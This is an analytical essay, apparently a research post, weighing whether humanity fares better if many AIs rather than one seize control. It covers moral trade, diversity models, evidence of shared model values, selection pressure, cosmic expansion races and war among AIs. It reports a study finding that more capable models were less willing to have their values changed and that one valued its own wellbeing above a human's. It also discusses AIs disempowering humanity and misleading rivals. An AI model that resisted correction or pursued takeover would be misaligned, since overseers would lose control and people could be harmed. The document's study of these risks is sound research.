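Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes a trade between Annie, who cares a lot about recycling, and Bob, who cares a lot about litter. Bob agrees to start recycling if Annie stops littering, and both think the world has improved. The paper also describes a trade on a cosmic scale, between a group that wants a pleasant, recognisable utopia and a much smaller group of total utilitarians. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes all the other galaxies we can reach, each gets nearly everything it wanted.

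Superintelligent parties would lose some reasons to trade. For example, investors often trade because their forecasts differ, and good enough advice would bring those forecasts together. But Forethought expects other reasons to last, because some parties will care about particular places, some will want their goods sooner, and some will mind risks that nobody can remove, such as the chance that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. Advanced AI might also make contracts impossible to break.

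The gains could be very large. Suppose ten AIs have equal shares of all resources, and one of them wants to fill the universe with good lives. Each of the other nine is almost fully satisfied with 1 per cent, as long as it can choose which 1 per cent. The good AI lets the others have what they want most and receives the rest, about 91 per cent. Since ten AIs have a 65 per cent chance of including a good one, the expected value is roughly 0.6, six times what a single AI offers. This assumes that the other nine are easily satisfied, that they keep the bargain, and that none destroys the good AI before the bargaining begins.

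Linear values make trade between AIs harder. If two AIs each want as much of the universe as possible for their own purposes, neither can give up any of it without losing something it values. Forethought points out that parties with similar values may gain least of all. Two people who both care about worship but follow different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Parties can still trade if a third option serves both. For example, if one wants blissful beings and the other wants wise ones, they can agree to create beings who are both. But if each has a very particular idea of the best use of resources, a mixture will probably be poor by both standards.

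The rules for making decisions also matter. A majority that decides everything by vote could forbid what a minority values most, even if the majority would lose almost nothing by allowing it. An AI that can bargain can also make threats, which might leave the world worse off than if no one could bargain.

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argued that agents competing for power can each expect to do better by compromising than by fighting to win everything. People still disagree about how much to rely on this. In March 2026, a forum discussion, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, considered a paper on whether the United States and China should agree in advance how to share the future. The paper suggested that even two rival systems might allow comparison, healthy competition and moral trade. A commenter thought war, threats and a wasteful scramble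 for space were also important possibilities, and preferred that the two countries build one superintelligence together. A single AI built to follow a negotiated compromise would keep much of the benefit of variety without the rivalry, but people who expect to lose control of AI can't count on this, because they doubt that anyone could give an AI the agreed values.

### Forethought's model of moral diversity

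Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (April 2026) is the most detailed attempt to work out how many parties should share power, though it is about people rather than AIs. Forethought worries that AI will let a small group seize control of a country or the world, and asks how many different people should hold power if the aim is a future close to the best possible. The paper assumes that the correct moral view is linear.

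The main model has three kinds of powerholder. *Bodhisattvas* want to fill as much of the universe as possible with diverse, flourishing beings. *Rivals* also want vast resources, but for something incompatible, such as leaving space untouched or filling it with copies of themselves. *Easygoers* care about what happens nearby and very little about distant galaxies. After an auction of space, the easygoers own the Milky Way and its neighbours, which they have bid up in price, and the bodhisattvas and rivals divide everything else cheaply. With B bodhisattvas and R rivals, who are equally rich on average, the future achieves

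B / (R + B)

of its potential value.

Let p be the proportion of bodhisattvas in the population from which powerholders come, and q the proportion of rivals. While there are so few powerholders that they probably include neither, each new one is what Forethought calls another shot on goal. Once there are plenty of both, the bodhisattvas' expected share settles at p/(p + q), and more people only make it more predictable. Putting the two together, and counting the future as worth nothing if there is no bodhisattva, the expected value for N powerholders is

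p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)ᴺ].

If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival, this comes to 0.0001 for a single ruler, 0.09 for a thousand powerholders, 0.43 for ten thousand and 0.50 for a hundred thousand.

Nobody knows how common bodhisattvas are. Forethought multiplies three guesses: 0.1 to 50 per cent of people are committed strongly enough to doing good with most of their resources, 10 to 50 per cent of those would reflect in the right way, and 1 to 100 per cent of those would start from the right intuitions. The result is between 1 in a million and 1 in 4. Because this range is so wide, each tenfold increase in the number of powerholders is about as useful as the last, until the number reaches a hundred thousand to a million. If rivals are much more common than bodhisattvas, the gains stop earlier, at around 1/q powerholders.

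#### Shared projects

If many powerholders want vast resources for themselves, a lone bodhisattva gets little, and the case for diversity has to rest on cooperation. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) defines a moral public good as something many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries. Suppose each person gains 1 from every unit of resources spent on their own private project and m from every unit anyone spends on a shared one. If m is below 1, contributing alone leaves a person worse off than spending privately. But if all N people agree to contribute a unit, each gives up 1 and gains m × N, so the agreement is worthwhile once N is at least 1/m. Forethought guesses that m could be anywhere from one in a million to 1, which again favours having up to about a million powerholders.

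Larger groups can also make such an agreement harder to reach, because their members have more chances to find allies for something narrower. If ten parties each value a common project at 0.11, funding it together brings each of them 1.1, slightly more than the 1 each would get alone. But if the ten fall into five pairs, and each pair shares an aim that both members value at 0.8, each party gets 1.6 by funding its pair's aim instead.

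#### Reflection and destroyers

Forethought also expects diverse powerholders to think better. A lone dictator may hear only from people and AIs who flatter him, and most of this danger disappears with ten to a hundred powerholders who can contradict one another. A few people may hold rare moral insights that others would accept if someone with enough resources worked them out, which is a reason to have up to about ten thousand powerholders.

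The argument against ever larger numbers is that some powerholders might want to destroy everything. Such a *destroyer* could start a space race that burns up resources to no purpose, or trigger a physical catastrophe on a galactic scale. Others might threaten to do this to extort concessions, and then carry out the threat. In the model, a single destroyer reduces the value of the future to zero. Forethought guesses that between one person in ten thousand and one in a hundred million is a destroyer, in which case adding powerholders beyond about ten thousand does more harm than good. It gives this risk less weight than the benefits because it doubts that one actor could do so much damage unnoticed. The other powerholders could demand proof of good behaviour before letting anyone leave the solar system.

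This reasoning leads Forethought to estimate an optimum of 10⁴ to 10⁶ powerholders, though it acknowledges that the figure is fragile because it depends on guesses that span several orders of magnitude. It thinks the true optimum is probably higher, partly because concentrated power is unfair and tends to go to bad people. The estimate also assumes that powerholders differ as much as randomly chosen living humans do, whereas members of a clique that seized power together would be much more alike.

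### What changes when the powerholders are AIs

A multipolar takeover would probably involve only a handful of independent value systems, which puts most of the gain in Forethought's model out of reach. If the proportion of bodhisattvas is equally likely to lie in any order of magnitude between 1 in a million and 1 in 4, the chance of having at least one is 2 per cent for a single powerholder, 8 per cent for five, 13 per cent for ten and 68 per cent for ten thousand. Five AIs would still be four times as likely as one to include a bodhisattva, but both chances are low.

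However, human proportions may be the wrong guide. Nobody selected the human population for goodness, while AI developers are at least trying to give their systems good values. If they succeed one time in ten, having a handful of AIs instead of one makes it much more likely that at least one has good values. On the other hand, most humans are easygoers, at least for now, and there is little reason to expect this of AIs that have just seized the world, since an AI that wanted only a little would have had less reason to take over.

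The expected value depends heavily on the proportion of rivals. With five AIs and a 10 per cent chance that each is good, the formula gives an expected value of 0.41 if there are no rivals, 0.34 if a tenth of AIs are rivals, 0.19 if four-tenths are, and 0.10 if every AI that isn't good is a rival, which is the same as for a single AI. The advantage of having many AIs therefore depends on the bad ones being easy to satisfy, and someone who thinks every unaligned AI would be a relentless maximiser should expect no gain.

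Destroyers might also be more common among AIs that have gone wrong than among people. If one AI in ten is good, one in twenty is a destroyer and the rest are easygoers, the expected value is 0.10 with one AI, 0.33 with five, 0.40 with ten, 0.32 with twenty and 0.08 with fifty. The best number is then ten, far fewer than ten thousand.

Two further assumptions of the model seem less plausible for AIs than for people. The model allocates space by auction, which assumes that everyone respects property rights, but AIs that had just disempowered humanity might use force instead. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, sees no reason to expect the side with better values to win a fight. The model also assumes that the powerholders' basic outlook changes only when reflection improves it, but competition among AIs might erode good values.

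### Many AIs with slightly wrong values

So far we have assumed that each AI either has good values or doesn't, with a modest chance that it does. But if values are fragile, an AI with almost the right values counts as a failure, and the chance of good values is probably very low.

Forethought argues that two people who both want the most happiness possible would still have to agree on what happiness is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including ones nobody has ever had. If no moral facts settle these questions, the two seem very unlikely to reach the same answers. MacAskill thinks that even if humans avoid catastrophe, the future will probably be less than a tenth as good as the best we could feasibly reach. He accepts that a society run by AIs could reach a near-best future, but only if those AIs converge on the right moral view and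 are motivated to act on it.

If one superintelligence would fill the universe with paperclips, several with different odd goals might fill it with paperclips, staples and drawing pins, which is no better for someone who wanted happy people. The AIs also may not stay separate. Agents that can make binding agreements would look for every gain from cooperation, and one way to get all of them is to combine their goals into a single weighted goal and pursue it together. The group would then behave like one agent with strange values.

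Nobody has shown that real AIs would merge neatly, or that they would divide up space and each optimise its own part without regard to the rest. But people who feel that many AIs must be less frightening than one have struggled to say why.

The most common reply is that among many AIs, one is more likely to have your values. This is the sampling argument again, and it doesn't answer the objection, which concerns a world where none of the AIs has exactly your values. If small differences in values ruin the outcome, the chance that one of a handful of AIs matches yours exactly is close to zero. Hoping that AIs will have complicated values doesn't answer the objection either, because they might value fifty things and still not value what you do.

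Another idea is that rivals keep each other from going to extremes. Perhaps a future goes badly wrong only when an agent moves from getting 90 per cent of what it possibly could to getting 99.9999 per cent, and competition stops anyone from going that far. Convincing examples are hard to find. An AI with only a tenth of the galaxies can still use that tenth completely single-mindedly.

Some people also suspect that agents who have to live alongside each other produce something healthier than any of them would alone, as a lively city is better than any one planner's design. This may be partly right, but a city's residents are all human and want broadly similar things. Nobody has explained why friction between AIs that don't care about human ends should produce what humans value.

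A more down-to-earth reply compares humans among AIs to an entirely selfish man in today's society. The rest of the world is billions of times more powerful than he is and doesn't share his goals, yet it doesn't kill him and take his belongings. Laws, norms and a certain respect let him keep a small share to use as he likes. Humans might hope for the same from AIs. This is plausible for surviving humans with modest wishes, who need only a little. But people make and enforce the laws that protect him partly because they are vulnerable themselves, and it isn't clear that superintelligent AIs would extend those laws to creatures that pose no threat to them. The example also doesn't show that a world of many powers is good by the standards of someone who has no power.

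A better hope is that an AI will be nice, in the sense that it values others getting what they want for its own sake. Even without exactly human values, an AI that gives just 1 per cent of its concern to human wishes could leave humans very well off. Five AIs offer more chances of finding one like this than a single AI does. The sampling argument is much stronger for surviving humans than for the total good in the universe, because far more sets of values include some kindness towards us than agree with ours about the best use of a galaxy.

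It is also unclear how fragile values are. If an AI trained to be helpful and honest ended up with a slightly odd idea of helpfulness, nobody knows how far its ideal future would be from ours. The paperclip example makes fragility look certain because paperclips have nothing to do with what humans want. People who care mostly about preventing suffering might not even object to a universe full of paperclips.

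### Whether AIs from different developers differ

More AIs mean more chances of good values only if those chances are independent. Carlsmith points out that alignment may succeed or fail for all developers together, which is one reason to doubt that the chances are independent. Researchers have begun to look for more direct evidence.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) measured language models' preferences by asking them to choose between pairs of outcomes and working out the scores that best explained each model's choices. The researchers compared the scores of every pair of models using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of scores point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated, and ranked the models by their results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. More capable models had more similar preferences. Their scores also differed less from those of the four models closest to them in ability.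 This held across different families of models. The researchers suspect the cause is that developers train on much of the same text.

In another test, they scored models on 150 proposed American policies, such as abolishing the federal death penalty, and compared them with more than 30 politicians and party averages simulated by another language model. Most of the models had similar political positions, which the researchers link to earlier reports that language models lean left.

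Models don't always prefer what their makers would choose. In the same research, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's. More capable models were more strongly opposed to gaining power by force, which is good news, but also less willing to have their values changed.

This is the most relevant evidence on whether AIs share values, and it suggests that five laboratories may give the pessimist far fewer than five independent chances of good values. But the models were answering questions about fairly ordinary outcomes, on which most sensible agents would agree. Value fragility concerns the small differences that remain, which may matter only when an agent has the power to remake everything. Two models could score almost identically on the 150 policies and still have quite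 different goals for how to use a galaxy.

There is also evidence that models write alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They converted the answers into numbers that represent their meaning and measured how close they were. The average similarity between two models' answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 across pairs of models, against 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers. DeepSeek-V3, from China, and OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 0.81, and they used some of the same phrases when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. Jiang and colleagues think the models may share data sources or have learned from text that other models wrote, and they warn that combining several models may not give real diversity.

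Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that much of this similarity comes from answering the same question, since two answers about iPhone cases will resemble each other whoever writes them. They compared pairs of answers that responded to the same request but expressed different ideas, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs passed 0.8, the original paper's threshold for convergence. The original paper's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some real sameness remains, but less than the first comparison implied.

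They also checked the best-known example, in which 25 models wrote a metaphor about time. They asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to do the same, and 80 per cent of the answers compared time to a river. In answers from 43 older open-weight models, the figure was 90 per cent. It is unclear whether the models agree more than people would, because humans have compared time to a river since antiquity and nobody has measured how often people today would do so. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human answers in a small pilot, but didn't use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

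Telling a model to write as a poet known for startling imagery more than tripled one measure of variety, though the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise. A model's default answer is therefore weak evidence of the range of answers it can produce, and a taste for rivers is almost no evidence of what an AI would do with power. The preference study is much more relevant to the pessimist's argument.

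Having several AIs raises the chance that at least one is aligned, but by less if their alignment tends to succeed or fail together. Suppose each of five AIs has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one is aligned is about 41 per cent. If their outcomes are independent only half the time, and all five succeed or fail together the other half, the chance falls to about 25 per cent, still well above the 10 per cent for a single AI. If they always succeeded or failed together, the chance would be 10 per cent, the same as for a single AI.

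The policies that best prevent a single winner may also worsen the problem of AIs being too similar. A trailing developer catches up fastest by copying the leader's methods, training on its outputs or taking its weights. A developer with unusual data and methods would add more variety but probably take longer to catch up.

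## What competition among AIs does to their values

The calculations so far assume that AIs keep the values they had when humans lost control. That assumption may be wrong if the AIs keep competing with each other. The mixture of values in the world could change a lot even if no individual AI's values changed.

Natural selection will act on AIs if they differ from one another, some of the differences affect how fast an AI gains resources and copies itself, and the copies resemble the original. An AI that is keen to expand will then leave more copies than one that prefers to do other things, such as looking after humans. Over successive rounds of copying, AIs that are keen to expand will become more common, even if nobody intends this. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that natural selection would favour AI systems over humans. Human institutions might lose influence in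 this way before any takeover, but anyone who thinks loss of control is likely also has to consider how selection would change the AIs afterwards.

Competition could change AIs' values much faster than it has changed ours. Human desires still fit the circumstances of our distant ancestors. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks constantly, for example, but hardly any man does. Bostrom (2004) points out in *The Future of Human Evolution* that a digital mind could copy itself almost at once and that the copy would need no childhood, so a population of such minds might double in days. The economy couldn't grow that quickly, so unless something limited copying, average income would fall until most of these minds had barely enough to keep running.

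### Spending now or reinvesting

Suppose two AIs start with equal resources, and whatever they reinvest doubles in each period. One of them spends 10 per cent of its resources every period on something it values, such as art or human welfare, and reinvests the rest. The other reinvests everything. The spender multiplies its resources by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 each period while its rival multiplies them by 2, so the spender loses a tenth of its relative position every time. After n periods its share of their combined resources is

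0.9ⁿ / (1 + 0.9ⁿ).

The table also shows what happens if it spends 1 per cent or a millionth.

| Doublings by the rival | Share if it spends 10% | Share if it spends 1% | Share if it spends a millionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 37% | 49% | 50% |
| 10 | 26% | 47% | 50% |
| 20 | 11% | 45% | 50% |
| 37 | 2% | 41% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 27% | 50% |

Going from one star to a hundred billion, roughly the number in a galaxy, takes about 37 doublings. (Growth through space couldn't keep doubling, because ships can't outrun light, so this only gives a sense of scale.) If two AIs started equal and one gave up a tenth of its resources in each period while the other gave up nothing, the first would end with a fiftieth of their combined resources. If it gave up a tenth of each period's gains instead, its share would decline about half as fast, and it would still hold 26 per cent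 after 20 doublings.

The spender still gets richer, though. By the time its rival has doubled its wealth ten times, to 1,024 times what it started with, the spender has 357 times its own starting wealth. Bostrom says being outcompeted can mean running out of resources and dying out, or holding an ever smaller share. He thinks the second would still be a disaster, because the expanders would use up space, sunlight and matter that others would have put to better use. He also doubts that AIs with nearly all the wealth would keep respecting the property of the rest.

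### The race for space

The worry about expanders goes back at least to Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, an economist's model of how civilisations would spread between the stars. In the model, a colony builds up resources at one star and then launches "seeds" towards others. Nobody can enforce ownership of an empty star system, so it goes to whoever arrives first. If seeds travel a distance x and a new generation begins every T years, the frontier moves at a speed of x/T. Selection pushes this speed up as far as it will go, subject to

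(seeds launched per colony) × (chance that each seed survives) ≥ 1.

At the highest speed the two sides are equal, which means that only one of the seeds a colony launches goes on to found another colony. Suppose instead that colonies at the frontier usually founded two others. Some could launch a little earlier or aim a little further, and although slightly fewer of their seeds would survive, they would still grow in number while pulling ahead. Their descendants would become the new frontier, and this would repeat until each colony founded only one other.

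Such colonists devote themselves to staying in front. Hanson compares them to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. Colonists who fall behind keep their ancestors' preferences, so they hurry after the frontier instead of building anything lasting. He was partly trying to explain why astronomers see so many unused stars and no aliens. If AIs spread in this way, even a galaxy that started with many sets of values might end up with little besides abandoned launch sites.

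The model assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, that colonies act independently, and that the wave has travelled far enough for selection to decide who leads it. Hanson lists property rights, cooperation between colonies, and slower waves of colonists with other preferences among the things he left out. In a mailing-list discussion, he argued that property rights would be hard to enforce at the frontier because colonists there already move at the fastest speed anyone can sustain, so the resources needed to catch someone who slips ahead grow roughly exponentially with the head start. He was less sure about variation, saying in a later message that it wasn't clear how much such self-copying probes would mutate.

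The length of the hops also matters, because selection needs many generations. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, contrasts Hanson's short hops with a plan in which probes travel very long distances, so there are few generations and each uses limited resources. Competition would then have much less time to reshape values, but the plan isn't designed for speed and a faster rival might beat it.

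Hanson (2008) argues in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. In nature, genes cooperate within a body and animals within a tribe, but there is little coordination on larger scales. AIs that could make agreements across a solar system might prevent a competitive race from starting.

### Minds that only work

Bostrom describes two scenarios that don't require space travel. In one, digital minds start to buy abilities they used to have themselves, such as arithmetic and language, from specialist programs, and eventually some buy their decision-making too. More efficient minds gradually replace those that prefer to do these things themselves. The result could be a very rich and intelligent society in which nothing is conscious. In the other scenario, the minds stay conscious, but humour, friendship, games and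 art disappear because constant dull work is more productive.

Competition turned bacteria into creatures with music and morals, but Bostrom thinks we read too much into our own history if we take this as a sign that it might eventually do the same for AIs. If life died out early on 99.9 per cent of planets, everyone able to think about the question would still be living on one of the exceptions, looking back on a long record of success. And even if the rise of intelligent life was nearly inevitable, the trend need not continue.

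Another hope is that AIs might go on making beautiful things to impress each other. Peacocks grow extravagant tails because only a healthy bird can grow one, and human art and wit may have spread partly for similar reasons. Bostrom gives several reasons for doubt. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, which AIs wouldn't need. An auditor who could inspect an AI directly would be a more efficient way to prove its quality, much as banks ask for a customer's statements and don't look at their watch. And a display can use up a lot of resources yet be worthless in itself, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in north-western America competed by destroying their own wealth.

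He thinks we have no strong evidence against either scenario, though he doesn't claim that either will happen. If they are the default, he argues, only a singleton could prevent them. One power among many could tax the joyless minds and subsidise the others, but it would grow more slowly than powers that didn't, and would eventually have to drop the policy or be marginalised. A singleton could keep the policy for ever because it has no outside competitors.

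Bostrom's argument works only if the singleton wants to protect good things, and the pessimist expects one that doesn't. An AI that wanted paperclips would be just as free from competition, and would use that freedom to make paperclips. A singleton also may not escape selection entirely, since its parts might compete for influence, and settlers who left at close to the speed of light would be very hard to bring back.

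### Saving first and spending later

The spender in the table could have kept its half by reinvesting everything until growth ended and only then spending on what it valued. It also did badly by its own standards, because everything it spent over 37 doublings, plus what it had left at the end, comes to about 2.3 per cent of what it could have spent by waiting. An AI that cares about the distant future as much as the present would work this out in advance. An AI that wants galaxies full of happy people has the same reason to grow first as one that wants galaxies full of paperclips, so competition would then remove impatient AIs without favouring some patient AIs' values over others.

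People who discuss AI risk call a more general version of this the *strategy-stealing assumption*. The name comes from an argument about board games. In a symmetric game where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a guaranteed winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy. Similarly, a benevolent AI should be able to copy whatever plan a ruthless one uses to gain resources. If benevolent AIs start with a tenth of the world's resources, they should end up with about a tenth of the influence over the future.

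This is only a rough guide. The mathematical results behind it cover games with a fixed total to divide, but AIs can waste or destroy what they are competing for. Some goals may also give AIs a competitive advantage, since a simple goal that anyone can check is easier to train into an AI and easier for a group to organise around.

Good values are also at a disadvantage because some of them require action now. An AI that wants paperclips loses nothing by waiting a billion years to start making them. An AI that cares about people who are suffering today has to use some of its resources to help them now, or give up part of what made its values good. The table suggests that it could use 1 per cent without much harm, but not 10 per cent.

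Carlsmith also argued in a talk that values such as consciousness, beauty and the prevention of suffering may lose to "locust-like" ones that seek growth and power for their own sake. He thinks this could happen even if humans solve the technical problem of alignment, and considers it a deeper threat than wasteful conflict.

A civilisation that eventually wants to fill its stars with rich and happy lives seems able to spread through space almost as fast as one that only wants to spread. Both would send out probes that copy themselves. The first would have to add instructions about what to do at the end, which might take up a billionth of a probe's memory and a far smaller proportion of its mass. If this made its probes slower by one part in a trillion, they would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after a journey of ten billion light-years, which is less than the difference that uneven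 distances between stars would make.

The calculation works because the reachable universe is finite. Space is expanding, so probes can reach only galaxies within some billions of light-years. If there were empty stars in every direction for ever, the same tiny handicap would leave the second civilisation a trillion light-years behind after a trillion trillion light-years, and its rival could surround it. The second civilisation could also never stop to enjoy what it had, because it would always gain more by reinvesting.

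An end to expansion should also limit the waste in Hanson's model. Burning a star system's resources for a slightly faster launch can make sense if the new colony will found thousands of others, but not if it is one of the last that anyone can reach. A civilisation that wanted to use its stars would therefore cut back on fuel well before expansion ended. A rival that only wanted to spread might burn everything in its own territory, so if the two began as equals, roughly half of the reachable stars might go to good use.

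The patient civilisation must also be able to keep its stars once it starts using its resources for what it values. If a rival can take settled systems by force, or win over the minds who live there, every AI has to keep putting resources into weapons and security, whatever its values, and never gets to use them for anything else. Interstellar distances probably favour defenders, so this may be a smaller problem far out in space than in the early years on Earth, when all the AIs are within reach of each other.

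### Keeping a goal through a redesign

Saving resources for later is pointless if the AI that eventually uses them has different values. Computers can copy data almost perfectly by checking several copies against each other, so random errors needn't be a problem. But the AIs that come to dominate will be new designs, perhaps after many generations, and it may be hard to check that a new design has kept the old one's values. Bostrom adds that minds also change through learning, growth and contact with one another. Preventing this would mean banning most experiments, and he thinks such a static society would be undesirable in itself.

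An AI that doesn't mind what its successors want can skip checking their values, and even a short delay for those checks can matter. Suppose a careless AI produces a successor every six months, a careful one takes seven, and each generation is twice as capable as the last. After five years the careless line has doubled in capability ten times and the careful one about eight and a half times, so the careless line is about 2.7 times as capable.

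However, an AI that makes no effort to preserve its goals in its successors has descendants that don't resemble it, and its own traits disappear. So selection probably favours some intermediate degree of care. Similarly, countries that founded colonies often lost control of them, yet spread their languages and customs much more widely than countries that stayed at home. The degree of care that selection favours may depend on how much is left to discover or claim. While AIs are still finding better designs or reaching unclaimed territory, an AI gains a lot from making a successor quickly, even if the successor's goals differ slightly from its own. Once everything has an owner and the best designs are known, it gains less from taking chances with its goals.

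If this is right, competition also works against AIs with a single narrow goal. A paperclip maximiser has to ensure that every later version of itself cares only about paperclips. An AI that values the success of a wide range of successors has an easier task, and should win over many generations. The surviving AIs might then be more like an unfamiliar species than a machine with one arbitrary aim, and it's less obvious that their future would be worthless. One guess is that it would be worth about a tenth as much as a future under human control. Nobody has a good way to check that number, and competition would also produce the minds in Bostrom's first scenario.

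The hope that competition will eliminate fanatical AIs and the argument that patience protects good values can't both apply to the same world. Patience protects good values only if AIs can preserve their goals through every redesign, in which case a paperclip maximiser could preserve its goals too. If goals are hard to preserve, the fanatical AIs disappear, but so does the AI that was saving resources to create a universe of happy people. Anyone who expects humans to lose control of AI has to judge which case is more likely, and today's systems provide little evidence about what superintelligent AIs could verify in each other.

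### What selection means for someone who expects a bad singleton

Competition makes little difference among patient AIs if they can preserve their goals exactly, their property is secure and expansion ends. The initial distribution of values then determines the outcome, and the earlier arguments for and against having several AIs are unaffected.

If the good AIs are impatient, having many AIs can be much worse than having one. Suppose there are five AIs, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of good values, and a future is measured by the share of resources that good AIs control. The expected share starts at 0.10, the same as with a single AI. If the good AIs spend 10 per cent of their resources in each period while the others reinvest everything, the expected share falls to about 0.003 after 37 doublings. With a single AI it would stay at 0.10 whatever the AI spent, because a good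 AI would have no rival to fall behind.

Selection could also reduce the gains from trade, which are large only if the AIs without good values are easy to satisfy. An AI that is content with a single galaxy has little reason to keep growing once it has one, but an AI that always wants more still has a reason to grow. Even if the good AI is patient and survives, most of its rivals after a long period of competition may be AIs that always want more. It would do best to bargain early, while the AIs with modest wishes still hold a large share of resources.

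Wider diffusion of AI gives selection more variants to act on. With open weights, anyone can retrain a model to be more eager to copy itself, and only a few people need to do so for selection to act on that trait. Bostrom similarly thinks that, among digital copies of human minds, even a perfect ban on new variants would fail if some of the original population already wanted only to multiply. A handful of developers would produce fewer variants, although they would all face the same commercial pressures.

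The figures are more encouraging for humans who hope to survive under AI rule. An AI that spent a millionth of its resources on human welfare would fall only about 0.1 per cent behind a rival that spent nothing, even after a thousand doublings. Selection this weak might never eliminate such a small amount of kindness, but AIs could lose it in other ways, for example through a careless redesign or during a period when they adopt a ruthless outlook because it seems to win contests.

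Keeping humans alive may not always take so few resources, either. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI with factories all over the solar system could leave it alone and give up very little. But in the early years all the AIs will be on Earth. If they race to build power stations and factories until the waste heat makes the planet uninhabitable, keeping humans alive might require huge shelters, and an AI that cared about us only slightly might not build them. A singleton with the same slight concern could build more slowly at no risk to itself, while competing AIs would have to agree to slow down.

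A pessimist who expects a singleton to create nothing of value has less to lose from competition among AIs, because the outcome would be worse only if competition produced something worse than nothing, such as vast numbers of conscious minds that work constantly and suffer. Someone who expects a singleton to be slightly kind, or to have a fair chance of good values, has much more reason to fear selection among competing AIs. The case for many AIs is therefore weakest for a pessimist who expects the winner of a race to be flawed but not monstrous, and who doubts that AIs could stop competing once they had started.

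## War, threats and agreements among AIs

In these calculations, AIs beat their rivals only by growing faster. Real AIs might also fight, and a war among them while they all share the Earth could kill humans too. But it is puzzling why very capable agents would go to war, since war destroys things that both sides want.

The standard treatment of this puzzle, for states, is James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Suppose two AIs both claim resources worth 100. The stronger has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each side 10. War is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to the stronger AI and 40 − 10 = 30 to the weaker one, so any peaceful split that gives the stronger AI between 50 and 70 is better for both. More generally, if the stronger side wins with probability p, and war costs the two sides fractions c₁ and c₂ of the prize, both prefer peace when the stronger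 side's share is between

p − c₁ and p + c₂.

War always destroys resources, so there is always some way to divide what is in dispute that both sides would prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon argued that rational states sometimes fail to agree on such a division mainly because they have private information or because nobody can enforce their promises.

### Secrets and unenforceable promises

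States know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals don't, and they have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the weaker AI thinks its rival is probably an ordinary one that would win 60 per cent of wars between them, but sees a 30 per cent chance that it is a strong one that would win 90 per cent. A strong rival expects 80 from fighting and won't accept less. If the weaker AI offers 80, it keeps 20 for certain. If it offers 50, an ordinary rival accepts and the weaker AI keeps 50, but a strong rival fights and the weaker AI gets nothing on average. Offering 50 is therefore worth 35 overall, so the weaker AI does that, and the two go to war three times in ten. A strong rival can't prevent this by announcing its strength, because an ordinary rival would make the same announcement.

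The lack of enforceable promises matters most when power is shifting. Suppose two AIs are competing for something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. The rising AI would win 30 per cent of wars today and 70 per cent next year, so its rival expects 60 from fighting now. Next year the rising AI could insist on at least 60, leaving its rival no more than 40, so the rival attacks now. The rising AI would be willing to promise to take only 40 next year, since a war today is worth 20 to it, but nothing would force it to keep that promise once it was stronger.

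*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's account to states, argues that both causes, especially the second, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war over advanced AI. It also mentions a third cause, a prize that can't be divided, such as a holy site. Fearon found this less convincing, because most disputes involve several issues and the parties can always draw lots. AIs might well fight over something indivisible, since only one of them can be the power that nobody overrules. They could also draw lots, with odds that match their strength, but the loser would then have to submit, which again raises the problem of enforcing promises.

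### What AIs could do that states can't

An AI could let its rival examine its code or test a copy of it. In the first example, a strong rival that could prove its strength would get its offer of 80, and there would be no war. Some secrets would be hard to share, though. If an AI's strength lies in a flaw it has found in its rival's defences, showing the flaw lets the rival repair it. An AI can show the code that runs in one data centre, but proving that it has no second data centre is much harder. Nobody today can reliably read a model's goals from its trained parameters. Superintelligent AIs might learn to, but an AI would still have to trust its reading of a mind that had strong reasons to mislead it.

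Binding commitments could solve more problems. An AI might rewrite itself so that it keeps a promise even when it would gain by breaking it. Two AIs could also build a third system together, give it control of their weapons and let it enforce the treaty. The rising AI in the example could then bind itself to take only 40, and neither side would have a reason to fight.

Setting up a way to enforce agreements takes time, and the danger is greatest early on, when AIs are improving fastest and their methods of checking each other are newest. If capability doubles every week and two AIs spend a month designing an enforcer, their original bargain may no longer reflect their relative strength.

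Two AIs could honestly disagree about who would win a war, even if they could inspect each other perfectly and studied the same facts. If each thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 100, and expects to lose 10 by fighting, then each expects to gain 60 from war, and no split of the prize can give both that much. AIs from one developer, with similar training, might seldom disagree so badly. AIs with very different designs might do so more often, which is a problem for pessimists about control, who want the AIs to be different.

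### Humans as bystanders

Humans could die in a war among AIs even if none of the AIs wanted them dead, as long as the AIs cared less about them than about winning. Early on, AIs will depend on the same power stations and factories as people do, so an attack on a rival's electricity would also cut off hospitals and water pumps. Many of those sites will still need human engineers, so an AI that wanted to stop its rival would have a reason to attack the engineers too. Smoke, fallout and disease also do far more damage to humans than to computers.

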